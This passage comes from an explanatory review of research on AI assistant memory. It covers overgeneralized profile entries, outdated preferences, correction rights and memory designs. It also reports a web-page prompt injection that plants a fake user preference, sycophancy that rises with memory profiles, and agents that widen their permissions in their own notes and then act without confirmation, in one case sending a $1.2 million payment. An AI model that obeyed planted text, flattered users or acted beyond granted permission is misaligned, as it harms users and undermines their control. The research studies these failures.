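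The participants considered 77% of the 215 conclusions accurate, and rated 22 (about 10%) as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. The conclusions were not ChatGPT's own memory entries. Participants chose about half of them because they stood out, and the tool chose the rest because it classified them as sensitive, so 10% is not an error rate for real profiles.

The ratings suggest that discomfort is an unreliable warning of errors. Excluding the 7% with a neutral accuracy rating, participants thought about 34 conclusions were wrong, and about a third of those did not make them clearly uncomfortable. Users might never bother to correct such errors, even after seeing them.

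Monteiro and colleagues also found that people wanted to correct or remove wrong conclusions, but some were content to keep an accurate one as long as they could limit who used it. In the interviews by Guo and colleagues, one user of AI companions wanted the companion to ask before using a memory. Another wanted to edit the stored memories and mark them as outdated or incorrect. Being asked would let users catch a mistake just before the memory is used, though the questions could soon become tiresome.

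None of these studies measured how often people open or edit their profiles. Xu and colleagues collected 179 incidents in which 146 people wanted an AI to forget something, but they recruited people who had had that experience, so the number does not show how common it is.

Donated ChatGPT histories provide indirect evidence of how often users correct a profile. Zaman and Hoque found that only 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates followed a direct command from the user. Dash and colleagues found a similar share, and their list of command words included "forget" as well as "remember". People seem to give ChatGPT few explicit instructions about its memory, but they can also correct a profile without using these command words, for example by saying "I'm not a vegetarian" or deleting an entry in the settings.

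### Why users miss this error

Someone checking forty entries would notice a wrong name, but could easily accept "User is budget-conscious" as fair, or even as a compliment. People tend to accept vague, mostly flattering descriptions of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. The effect may also have led participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues to judge accuracy too generously.

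The effects of a stored note can also be hard to see. When the models in Cahyono's experiment used their own notes about an anxious user, between 75% and 94% of the later answers that missed a critical item gave no sign of it. Many of these omissions may have had causes other than the note about anxiety, but either way nothing in the answer would prompt the user to make a correction.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wrong entry affects 20 answers in a year and that the user has a 10% chance of noticing each time. The chance of noticing at least once is then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the chance is only 2% each time, because the error only causes the assistant to leave out a restaurant or a warning, the chance of noticing at least once falls to 33%. Users will therefore mostly correct the conspicuous errors, and a profile that someone has corrected for years could still contain most of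 the less noticeable ones.

A user who does suspect a problem may correct entries that have no effect on the assistant's answers and miss the one that does. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) points out that memory viewers show what a system stores, which can differ greatly from what it uses. On LongMemEval, a test of long-term memory, 54% of the memories needed for the answers were never retrieved.

### Stated and implied corrections

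When people's circumstances change, they seldom say that their preferences have changed too. Someone who once asked for cheap dinners is more likely to say "I start my new job on Monday" than "Please stop looking for the cheapest option". A friend would probably take the first remark as a reason to stop suggesting cheap meals.

A December 2026 study of nine models and 27,720 test items found that models followed a new preference almost perfectly when users stated the change, according to Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026). When an event only implied the change, the models were right in 2.2% to 13.3% of cases, compared with 93.3% for people. This was worse than guessing, so the models must have been biased toward the old preference.

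Giving the models more computing time to reason did not solve the problem. Some models correctly worked out what the event meant for the user but were no more likely to act on it than models that had not. Presenting the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, but the assistants then began to override users' explicitly stated preferences.

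These second-hand figures deserve some caution because an AI writes Barlark and its article gives no example of a test item. The framing also affected the scores, so the lowest ones may not reflect everyday use. However, the high human score suggests that most people could infer the changes from the events.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a similar weakness in more detail in *STALE*. They wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory outdated without contradicting it. In one, a user who enjoys cycling to work every day later asks how to recover from a broken leg.

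They then tested each scenario with three questions. One asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. Another takes the old fact for granted, asking for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user "rides a bike every day". The last simply asks for a commuting plan for the week. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the existing models and memory systems, with 55.2% overall, but its results depended heavily on the question:

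| How the later remark affects the memory | Direct question | Question that assumes the old fact | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| It concerns the same fact, such as where the user lives | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| It concerns something else, such as an injury that rules out cycling | 69% | 14% | 55% |

When asked whether a memory was outdated, Gemini usually answered correctly, but when a question assumed the memory was still true, it mostly answered as if it were. GPT-5.4 scored only 15.7% overall. An overgeneralized profile entry might have the same effect as such a question, since "User is budget-conscious" puts the old assumption into the model's input even when the user hasn't said anything like it.

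Chao and colleagues also examined why the memory system LightMem failed. When a new remark arrived, the system found the old memory among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those old memories for an update, so it usually kept both versions. A later search could retrieve both, but the model still often answered from the old one.

Their own prototype, CUPMEM, decides what to do with old memories as soon as new evidence arrives. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mainly by rejecting questions with outdated assumptions. On ordinary requests, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM scored only 32% and 43% for the two kinds of change, lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro without it.

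Some of the changes in STALE are debatable. In one scenario, a user who has settled in Portland later complains that the heat has driven a scorpion indoors and into one of their boots. The benchmark treats this as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could equally be on holiday in Arizona. An assistant that changed the user's home address on this evidence would be making the error that corrections are supposed to fix.

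Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty on a larger scale in *HORIZONBENCH*. They simulated six months of conversations for 360 invented users whose preferences change after life events, then asked 25 models to choose which of five replies fitted the user's current preference. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, and most models did no better than the 20% expected from guessing. When models got a changed preference wrong, they chose the user's original preference more than a third of the time, compared with the 25% expected from a random choice among the four wrong replies.

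These scores are low partly because of how the researchers selected the questions. They kept a question only if five other models all got it wrong without the full conversation history, which favours questions whose correct reply looks unattractive at first.

The reply counted as correct can be hard to defend even when the user's history is available. In the paper's main example, a restaurant owner going through a breakup likes the assistant's stories and imagery and tells it to "keep that vibe next time". She later announces a run for city council, and the simulation changes her preference to step-by-step plans. When she asks for a confidence boost before a debate, a reply that tells a story counts as outdated. Running for office may well make someone want plans, but it would also be reasonable for an assistant to stick to her explicit request.

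Assistants need to be as cautious with implied corrections as with implied preferences. When a user mentions a new job, that is good evidence that they no longer need the cheapest dinners, but weak evidence that they now want expensive ones. Often the assistant should stop relying on the old entry without replacing it, or ask the user.

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tests whether assistants act on established preferences, ask about uncertain ones and change their behavior when a preference is revised. The models tested tended to rely on the earlier preference in all three cases, though training improved their choices.

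### The legal right to correction

Users also have legal rights that do not depend on a product's settings. In the European Union, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Article 16 gives them the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, "including by means of providing a supplementary statement". These rights can extend to inferences, because the regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that this phrase covers opinions and assessments as well as objective facts. California's privacy law explicitly includes in personal information the inferences a business draws to profile someone's preferences and characteristics, and it gives consumers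 the right to request correction of inaccurate information.

It is less clear whether an entry counts as inaccurate when it is only too broad. The court in *Nowak* said that accuracy depends on the purpose for which the data was collected, and a company might argue that "User is budget-conscious" was a fair summary of the user's requests. The right to complete incomplete data may suit this error better. A user could accept that the requests were real and still ask the company to add that the requests covered one month between jobs.

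## Which memory designs keep a request from becoming a trait?

A user who asks a company to add to their profile that some requests covered only one month between jobs is repeating details from the original message that the memory system could have kept. Researchers and developers have proposed changes to every step, from writing a memory to applying it. They have mostly tested these changes on related errors, such as relying on outdated preferences or bringing up irrelevant ones. No published test seems to follow a one-off request from the first memory entry to a later answer, with and without a fix.

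### Better entries at the writing step

One option is to keep passing requests out of the profile. *Jarvis* gives each user a profile and a separate store for tasks. A statement enters the profile only if a model scores it at least 0.8 on whether the speaker is explicitly stating a lasting fact or asking the assistant to remember one. In its example, a sixty-dollar limit for one night's errand stays in the task store. A similar rule in *CarryOn* (2026), a design for robot assistants, accepts "always cook 2 eggs from now on" and rejects "no salt this time".

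Both rules should keep out the request for cheap dinners, because "this month" marks it as temporary. They should also keep out "Give me bands like Nirvana", which states no lasting fact. The instructions in *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) are less clear. They tell a model to keep constraints such as a budget and drop passing states such as being tired, and the dinner request fits both descriptions, as it did with *MemBubble*'s prompt. They also tell the model to lean towards keeping things when memory has plenty of room, so a new user's first requests would get the least scrutiny.

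A strict rule also discards information that would be useful for the rest of the month, unless the system keeps it somewhere else. The alternative is to store the request as a request. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends tagging entries with their time, source, task and confidence. The records in *MemBubble* also include a verbatim quote, a time scope and a label for whether the user stated the preference or the system inferred it. With fields like these, "User is budget-conscious" could become:

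| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Event | User asked for the cheapest dinners |
| User's words | "Find me the cheapest dinners for this month, I'm between jobs" |
| Date | 3 March 2026 |
| For whom | The user |
| Reason | Between jobs (stated) |
| Scope | Dinners, until the end of March 2026 |
| Source | Link to the original chat |
| General thrift | Not stated; one request is weak evidence |

If the system guesses that the user is thrifty, it can store the guess separately, mark it as inferred and link it to this record. It could choose the label when it writes the entry, using the scale from Dash and colleagues' audit, which runs from directly stated to unsupported.

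The source field matters most when the text did not come from the user. Cahyono added a line addressed to AI assistants to a news article and had models summarise it. Every time, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved a preference for very short answers without warnings as the user's own. Later, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's missed a critical item, compared with 21% and 7% after the same article without the line. Marking the entry "from a web page" would have given the assistant a reason to ignore it.

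A system can also require a source for every claim it stores. MEMIR, described in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), stores passages from the conversation separately from the claims it draws from them, and each claim must point to at least one passage. On BEAM-100K, a test of memory for long conversations, MEMIR averaged 48.3 out of 100, while the best of five other systems averaged 40.7. The test covers skills such as putting events in order and recognizing when information is missing, so the result does not show that MEMIR stores fewer false traits.

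MEMIR's rule should reject an invented memory that has no source passage but, like *MemBubble*'s quotation rule, it could accept "User is budget-conscious". To catch that error, a person or a model has to read the passage and judge whether it supports such a general claim.

Labels also help only if the assistant uses them, and the agents in *Manufactured Confidence* followed confident wording instead. It may therefore be safer to also change the memory's wording, from "User is" to "User asked for", than to rely on a label alone.

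### Graded beliefs at the merging step

When a system merges its notes, it could record how strongly the evidence supports each claim instead of treating every claim as a fact. The support should change with new evidence and also with time. HabitusMem, the memory system that Lu and colleagues published in November 2026, takes its design from a standard formula for updating beliefs about something that can change:

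b_t(z_t) ∝ p(o_t | z_t) ∫ p(z_t | z_{t−1}) b_{t−1}(z_{t−1}) dz_{t−1}

Here z_t is the user's situation and preferences at time t, o_t is the latest thing the user said or did, and b_t is the assistant's belief. The integral carries the old belief forward while allowing for the chance that the user has changed, and the term before it adjusts the result for the new evidence.

Suppose that in March, based on the dinner request, an assistant estimates a 95% chance that the user is short of money. Each month, 20% of people who are short of money recover, and 2% of everyone else becomes short of money. With no further evidence, the estimate should fall to about 24% by October. An assistant that had stored "User is budget-conscious" as a fact would still be acting on it then.

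HabitusMem uses a trained language model, called the writer, instead of calculating such probabilities. The writer reads the original history and the current request and produces short records with four fields. The claim describes the user, and the evidence lists the messages behind it, which shows how well supported the claim is. The scope states where the claim applies, and the status states whether it is active, superseded by something newer or retracted by the user. An order for oat milk, for example, can have the scope "this delivery only". The writer passes on only the records that bear on the current request, so the oat milk should not affect the next order.

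Lu and colleagues compared HabitusMem with content-based memories, which store or retrieve pieces of what the user said and leave the assistant to work out what still holds. PersonaMem-v2, their main test, has 5,000 multiple-choice questions that depend on long chat histories. Two models answered them:

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-397B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.6% | 26.3% |
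| Best content-based memory | 48.9% | 43.8% |
| HabitusMem without evidence, scope and status fields | 52.4% | 46.5% |
| HabitusMem | 53.7% | 48.4% |
| Whole history | 56.9% | 52.2% |

HabitusMem beat the best content-based memory by 4.8 and 4.6 percentage points, but a version trained without the three extra fields kept most of that lead. When the full version had to write the memory without the current request, accuracy fell to about 40% and 34%. So the gain seems to come mainly from writing a new memory for each question.

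The test is also a poor measure of overgeneralization. In *PERMA*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticize PersonaMem-v2 for assuming that implied cues reflect stable preferences, when many cues in real conversations are situational. HabitusMem's training examples have a similar weakness. When the researchers inserted a user's current preference into an example, they set its scope to "always". A writer that learned this pattern too well could mark a passing request as "always", which is the error the scope field should prevent.

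Lu and colleagues came closer to testing that error, using small sets of ten questions. The extra fields made no difference in the pairs about presents. In the retraction cases, the full writer marked the withdrawn preference as retracted all ten times, while the version without the fields never did. Even so, Qwen followed the retraction in only one case and DeepSeek in two.

Recording a preference's scope, meaning when it applies, does not guarantee that the assistant will follow it. When a preference applied only with a partner present and the user asked about being alone, Qwen answered correctly ten times out of ten with the full records and seven times without the fields. DeepSeek answered correctly only twice with the full records.

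Simpler memory formats may lose the condition attached to a preference before the assistant can use it. On *VehicleMemBench* (2026), a test for assistants in cars, Qwen3-Max scored 52 on conditional preferences with a running summary and 38 with a store of simple labels and values. The gap was smaller when preferences conflicted, with scores of 68 for the summary and 61 for the store.

With graded beliefs, a system can also wait before deciding what a burst of interest means. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which draws on a million records of real online activity, recommends treating a short-lived spike as a single episode unless later evidence reinforces it. It also argues that memory records need to include evidence against a preference and conditions for when to stop using it. About 1% of the preference histories it extracted were spikes, but this does not measure how often people make one-off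 requests to an assistant.

### Deciding what applies to the present question

Even a well-written memory can be a poor guide to answering the user's current question. *QUMem* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves much of the interpretation until the user asks something. It divides the history into episodes wherever the subject changes, then extracts facts, preferences and more general "insights" from each one. Every memory keeps its position in time and a link to the messages it came from.

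When the user asks a question, three model-based agents run in sequence. The first identifies what the assistant needs to know about the user, the second plans the searches, and the third determines which preferences apply now. Suppose the formerly unemployed user asks in October what to cook for friends. The agents might search for the user's current budget, find both the March request and a later message about a new job, and infer that the meal doesn't have to be cheap.

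On PersonaMem, an earlier test of changing preferences, QUMem raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to 61.0%. Mem0, the best of the three other memory systems tested, reached 53.0%. Removing QUMem's three agents lowered its accuracy to 54.5%, a bigger drop than removing either of its other two main parts. This supports interpreting memories when they are used, but the test does not separate one-off requests from lasting preferences.

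QUMem could even create new traits. In one of the paper's examples, the user joins a swimming club and prefers swimming classes with a supportive atmosphere, and QUMem stores the insight that the user "tends to choose low-pressure exercise environments". That guess would be reasonable after several such choices, but it overgeneralizes from one club. The link to the original messages makes it possible to check the guess.

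A simpler design sorts memories by area of life. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same memories either as one list or under headings such as health, education and finance. They used *PersistBench* to measure leakage from one area into answers about another. Leakage averaged about 56% with the single list. In the best version, which could add its own headings, leakage fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points. Failures to use helpful memories also fell, from 23.3% to 20.7%.

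Headings might keep a note about money worries from affecting career advice, but the researchers found that they work less well for memories that span several areas, as memories about money often do. Headings also don't help when a preference and a request belong to the same area, as they nearly always did in the *PairPref* test by Lu and colleagues. And "User is budget-conscious" would be just as overgeneralized under the heading "finance" as in a plain list.

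Developers could also train assistants to use memory as people want, which requires a reward model to score answers during training. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A model wrote one answer with the person's memories and the other without them. When the model had ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without them 41.9% of the time. When the instructions encouraged it to use memories wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers chose pairs with large differences, so these figures do not describe everyday use.

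GPT-5.2 was a poor substitute for these people as a judge. In the pairs where people had a clear preference, it chose the answer with memories 67% of the time, compared with 45% for people. An assistant trained on its judgments would learn to use memories more than people want.

The new reward model scores several features of each answer and learns from people's choices how much weight to give each feature. It predicted 72.8% of clear preferences, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2. That is close to the limit, since people who repeated the task three days later made the same choice in 73.9% of cases where their first preference was strong. The model also penalizes assumptions about the user that the question does not justify, which should discourage an assistant from acting on an overgeneralized trait.

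But it gives more weight to headings and length than to that penalty. The researchers fitted it to only 291 clear choices and have not yet used it to train an assistant. People can also penalize only the assumptions they notice, so an assistant could still learn to leave out a warning without saying why.

Cahyono tested a remedy for such omissions. The model first lists one to three points the user must know, then consults the profile and adapts the answer. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing content than an instruction not to leave out important information. It also made models less likely to choose for the user in decisions that depend on the user's values. With a profile describing an anxious user who likes short answers, and a request to keep things simple, DeepSeek's rate of choosing for the user fell from 60% to 15% and Claude Haiku 5.5's from 40% to zero.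 The method doesn't change the profile, but it limits what a wrong entry can remove from an answer.

### The case for storing traits

*PACIFIC* argues for the opposite approach, in which an assistant infers personality traits and uses them to organise a long history. Its example is a friend who likes new experiences, finds parties draining and once mentioned a rooftop mixer. An assistant that searches for matching topics might recommend another mixer for Saturday. Someone who understood the friend would suggest trying something new alone or with a few close friends.

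Stored traits are useful when a user asks about something they have never discussed. A well-supported trait might help the assistant suggest a film, but a record of cheap dinners in March would not. A trait is also much shorter than the conversations behind it, and averaging many independent occasions can make an estimate of it fairly reliable.

The study tested models on questions that none of the supplied preferences answered directly. In its best results, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer 38% of the time with no preferences, 61.5% with five preferences that reflected various traits, and 99.25% with five that shared the trait relevant to the question. The researchers also trained a search tool to find unlabelled preferences that shared a trait. It raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 30% to 43%.

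However, a language model had generated the preferences and the correct answers around chosen traits, so traits were bound to predict the answers well. The dinner request doesn't reflect such a trait if the user was only short of money. The 99.25% figure also depended on the researchers already knowing which trait each preference expressed.

Gemini gave about eight fewer correct answers out of 400 when it received 25 mixed preferences instead of 5, a difference that could easily be chance. Even a real drop would only be a reason to select from a long history instead of supplying all of it, and a system could select by date, purpose or situation just as well as by personality.

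The study also tested trait labels in place of the preferences. Gemini still scored 97.75%, but its answer options had trait labels too, so it could match one label to another. Under the same conditions, Gemma's accuracy fell from 63% with the preferences to 38% with the labels.

Inferring the traits was also difficult. Given only a stated preference, Gemma identified the high end of each trait well but recognized the low end, such as a liking for routine over novelty, at most 40% of the time. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards socially desirable traits. If other models share this bias, their trait profiles would be wrong more often for some kinds of people than others.

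The two approaches can work together. An assistant could store a trait as an inference, link it to the requests behind it and let a more specific record override it. It could then use the trait to suggest a film when it has no better information, and ignore the trait when the user explains why tonight is different.

### What the remedies cost

An assistant could ask users how far each memory should apply, but identifying even a simple rule takes several questions. Tonni and Shahid designed an editor that lets users decide whether an assistant may recall a purchase and whether it may base recommendations on it. A one-off choice has six possible rules, and finding the one the user means takes three well-chosen examples. An explicit preference has twelve possible rules and takes four examples.

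Checking a rule with fewer examples can give false reassurance. In the pilot, each of the twenty participants chose a rule for the desk purchase and saw one use it allowed and one it blocked. Every possible rule would have blocked the second use, so that example did not help them judge their choice. Ten participants then wrongly predicted, or were unsure, what their rule would do in at least one of two further cases. The pilot did not test whether better examples would have helped.

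Few people would answer three questions about a month of cheap dinners, so most systems will have to guess. Strict filtering makes an assistant less useful. When Hannoon and colleagues supplied only the memories that closely matched the question, leakage fell from about 56% to 24%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 23% to 71%. Failing to use a memory might be acceptable when it concerns taste in music, but not when it records a peanut allergy.

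Fuller records also take up more space, and interpreting them takes more computing. HabitusMem gives the assistant a memory that is typically about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long, instead of the whole history of nearly 32,000. But its writer has to run again whenever the history or the question changes, which took about 17 seconds per question on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues report that QUMem builds its memories with about a fifth as many tokens as Mem0, but that figure does not include the work its three agents do for every question.

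Loss of privacy is the hardest drawback to avoid, because the reason for a request is often more sensitive than the request. The fuller record reveals that the user was unemployed in March 2026, which a reader couldn't learn from "User is budget-conscious." Monteiro and colleagues warn that personal details can reveal unexpected things about people when combined. HabitusMem also keeps the original history and can retain preferences that users have asked it to forget. In one example, a user asks the assistant to forget a love of modernist architecture, and the preference stays in memory, marked as retracted. This helps the assistant recognise what to avoid, but the user may have expected the information to be deleted.

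For the dinner request, a system could store "User wanted the cheapest dinners in March 2026 only" and leave out the unemployment. It could not connect that entry with later news of a job, but it would not need to, because the entry would stop applying at the end of the month. This works only when the user gives a time limit. If the user had written only "I'm between jobs", the system would have to store the reason, ask how long the preference should last, or choose an expiry date that might be wrong.

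## What goes wrong when values are inferred from such a profile?

Suppose the system stored only "User is budget-conscious", without the reason for the cheap dinners or an end date. In October the user asks whether to take a dull job that pays well or an interesting one that pays less. To recommend one, the assistant has to estimate how much the user cares about money compared with other things. Estimating what a person cares about from what they say and choose is called value inference. The stored entry can mislead the assistant here because it describes choices the user made while out of work.

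### Thrift or a shortage of money?

A simple model separates the two explanations for the cheap dinners. Each time the user chooses between a cheap meal and a more expensive one, the chance of choosing the cheap meal is:

P(cheap) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + βs))

Here θ is the person's lasting taste for thrift, s is 1 when money is short and 0 when it isn't, and β measures how strongly a shortage of money pushes this person towards the cheap meal. The logistic function turns θ + βs into the probability that they choose the cheap meal, which is 50% when the sum is 0 and rises as the sum grows.

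The assistant has seen the user only while money was short, and the user chose the cheap meal 88% of the time. Since s was always 1, θ + β must be about 2. Many pairs of numbers add up to 2:

| Taste for thrift (θ) | Effect of being short of money (β) | Chooses cheap when short of money | Chooses cheap once employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 73% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 50% |
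| −0.5 | 2.5 | 88% | 38% |
| −2 | 4 | 88% | 12% |

"User is budget-conscious" describes someone with a lasting preference for cheap meals (θ = 2), who would choose them even when employed. If θ is really −0.5, the user slightly prefers the expensive meal and will choose the cheap one only 38% of the time once employed. A profile that leaves out s, the effect of being unemployed, still predicts 88%.

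Recording more dinners from the same period wouldn't show which pair is right. If the user chose the cheap meal k times out of n, the probability of those choices in the order they occurred is p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k), where p is the logistic function of θ + β. Adding any number to θ and subtracting it from β leaves p unchanged, so every pair in the table fits the data equally well. More meals only make the estimate of the sum θ + β more precise, with a standard error of about 0.31 after 100 meals and about 0.03 after 10,000.

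Choices from a different situation help if the system records which situation they came from. If the user chooses 38 cheap meals out of 100 after starting the new job, θ is about −0.5 and β must be about 2.5. But if the system pools 50 meals from each period without recording s, it estimates that the user chooses cheap meals 63% of the time, which is wrong for both periods.

An assistant could also use what it knows about other people. If losing a job typically raises θ + βs by about 2.5, the assistant could guess from the first month that this user's θ is near −0.5. That guess depends on the user being typical, much as the estimate for the Nirvana request depended on how many people are fans. θ is also fixed in the model, although a long spell without work might make someone thrifty for life.

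*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a related but stronger result about values and irrationality. It divides behaviour into a reward function, which is what a person wants, and a planner, which is how the person turns wants into actions, mistakes included. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function if the planner can be odd enough. Someone who eats cheap dinners might value thrift and choose well, or love fine food and choose badly. Seeing the user employed would separate θ from β, but even complete knowledge of how someone behaves would not separate wants from mistakes. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this either, so an assistant needs assumptions about how people go wrong that it can't get from behaviour alone.

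### How profiles change advice

A profile can affect a decision that depends on the user's values even when the assistant doesn't explicitly estimate them. Cahyono found that a stored preference for short answers can lead a model to pick an option for the user without explaining the trade-off. On questions that depend on the user's priorities, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did this most often, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did it in 33% of answers and GPT-6 Luna in 3%. One user who had asked for brevity wanted to know whether to take the train or fly to Edinburgh with two young children. Gemini told them to take the train and gave two reasons for it, but none for flying.

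When a web page had planted a preference for very short answers without warnings, DeepSeek decided for the user in 95% of answers and Gemini in 80%. Notes about the user's character had much less effect. The rate was at most 10% when memory described the user as anxious and bad with numbers, and at most 3% with the models' own notes.

An inferred trait may still affect which information an assistant treats as too distressing for the user. All five models stored the user's passing remark about anxiety and numbers as a trait, in 78% to 100% of cases. Cahyono also examined the written reasoning of models given a description of an anxious user. DeepSeek decided to leave something out because of the user in 78% of its reasoning traces, compared with 1% when the memory was neutral. For a user about to buy a house near a river, it planned to "avoid numbers", and its answer omitted that flood cover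 usually starts only after 30 days, which an anxious buyer might especially want to know.

Across the models, most of the omissions occurred because the answers were shorter. Answers written with a stored preference or trait missed critical items 14 percentage points more often, but only 3 points more often than other answers of the same length. It is also unclear how much harm the omissions do. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, 20% to 23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed, whatever the memory contained. However, a capable model can use its own knowledge to fill gaps that a person with a generator and an attached garage may not be able to fill.

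A profile can also change how an assistant interprets feelings, which are often the best clue to what someone values. Fang and colleagues used a standard test of emotional understanding, keeping the 33 questions whose answers their reviewers thought should not depend on who was asking. In one, Kevin unexpectedly gets a promotion, and the correct answer is that he feels joy, whatever the user's own background.

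The study used 30 invented people, each with a privileged and a disadvantaged version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 91% of the questions correctly with no profile, 80% with the privileged profiles and 77% with the disadvantaged ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 85%, 82% and 77%. Adding a profile changed accuracy significantly in 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. The gap between privileged and disadvantaged profiles was usually smaller than the loss from having any profile, and it did not always favour the privileged. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, scored 66% with disadvantaged profiles and 59% with privileged ones.

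These profiles were full biographies, so the test does not show what effect one line about money would have. It does suggest a further risk for the user who was between jobs. If an assistant records a month without a salary as lasting hardship, it may interpret the user's later messages as coming from a poor person.

Profiles can also make an assistant more likely to tell users that they are right. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American students, who made an average of 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as too agreeable if it did not even hint that the person was at fault.

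| Model | Too agreeable with no context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

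For three models, a profile condensed from the conversations had a much larger effect than the conversations themselves. This may be partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalize and the conversations did not. How well the model understood the user's personality made no significant difference, and for some models even unrelated conversations made the answers more agreeable. The models therefore seem to have become more agreeable because they had a profile, or had been told to use one, rather than because they had worked out what these students valued and adapted to it.

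Political explanations followed a different pattern. The researchers asked two of the models to explain a possible policy on subjects such as immigration and taxes, using the students' conversations but not the memory profiles. The explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model could infer those views accurately. Accurate inference can therefore cause a problem too, because a student who wants to understand a policy gets a version that suits what they already think.

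The study is clearly limited because its participants were all students, the researchers built the memory profiles themselves, and most of the models are now old. GPT 5.1, the newest model, showed no significant change, so the effect is avoidable.

### When a preference becomes a permission

A user can disagree with an assistant's advice before anything happens, but an agent, meaning an assistant that can take actions such as buying things or editing files, may act on its guess before the user sees it. Ding and colleagues give the example of a preference for fast checkout that builds up over many conversations until the agent treats it as permission to skip confirmation on a purchase. The user may really want a faster checkout without having agreed to let the agent spend money unasked.

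This gradual widening is called scope creep, and it can happen without an attacker. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) simulated ordinary 24-turn conversations with the agent OpenClaw and examined what it had written to its long-term files. They scored the changes for weaker confirmation rules, wider use of tools and more unchecked action. Across four models, average scores after ordinary conversations ranged from 3.9 to 6.7, about the same as when the researchers inserted a malicious instruction. The scores have no natural unit and measure risky changes in the files rather than harmful actions.

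*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents acted when given notes from earlier sessions. The agents first did small coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote itself a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a simulated high-stakes task, where the agent could have found a problem by checking, or asked the user before acting.

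Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 went ahead unsafely less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. In one example, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Permission users had given during coding chores affected everyday tasks about as much as coding tasks.

A model that graded 599 of the notes judged 93% of them broader than what the user had said. One note read that the user does not want to be asked for confirmation before actions such as deletions, and it left out the chore the request was about. Better notes would not have been enough to prevent unsafe actions, because agents that received the original conversation instead still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases. They inferred a general rule from an exchange about a to-do file. The scenarios were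 designed to expose this failure, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

In the same study, users who had just lost a pet or a job asked for kindness instead of advice, and about half of the resulting notes contained a rule for judging the user's work. With such notes, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem over a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. Other users described being hurt by feedback that had let their errors through. Notes from those conversations led Opus 4.7 to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. In the terms of the choice model, a wish for kindness after a loss mostly reflects the situation, βs, but the agents stored it as θ.

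An agent that correctly infers what someone likes may still lack permission to act on it. In *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), fifteen people played shoppers with given profiles and decided whether an agent should buy an item automatically, confirm first or not buy it. Even in the most favourable cases, where the item suited the shopper, the price was normal and the shopper could return it, 37 of 63 judgements were against an automatic purchase.

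Sixteen models received the same cases with an instruction not to bother the user unless necessary. Depending on the model, they bought automatically in 39% to 87% of cases where the person had not allowed it. A short card listing that person's own rules lowered the range to 11% to 48%. The models followed explicit spending limits far more reliably and almost never bought an item priced above the limit. When an agent spends money, it is therefore much safer to rely on a limit set by the user than on inferred tastes.

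### Whose preferences should count?

Suppose the user, now employed, asks for a table at an expensive restaurant. The profile describes a thrifty person, and the user once mentioned wanting to save for a flat. The assistant could follow the preferences it has inferred from past behaviour, the request it has just received, or what the user would want on reflection. Writers on AI and values disagree about which it should follow.

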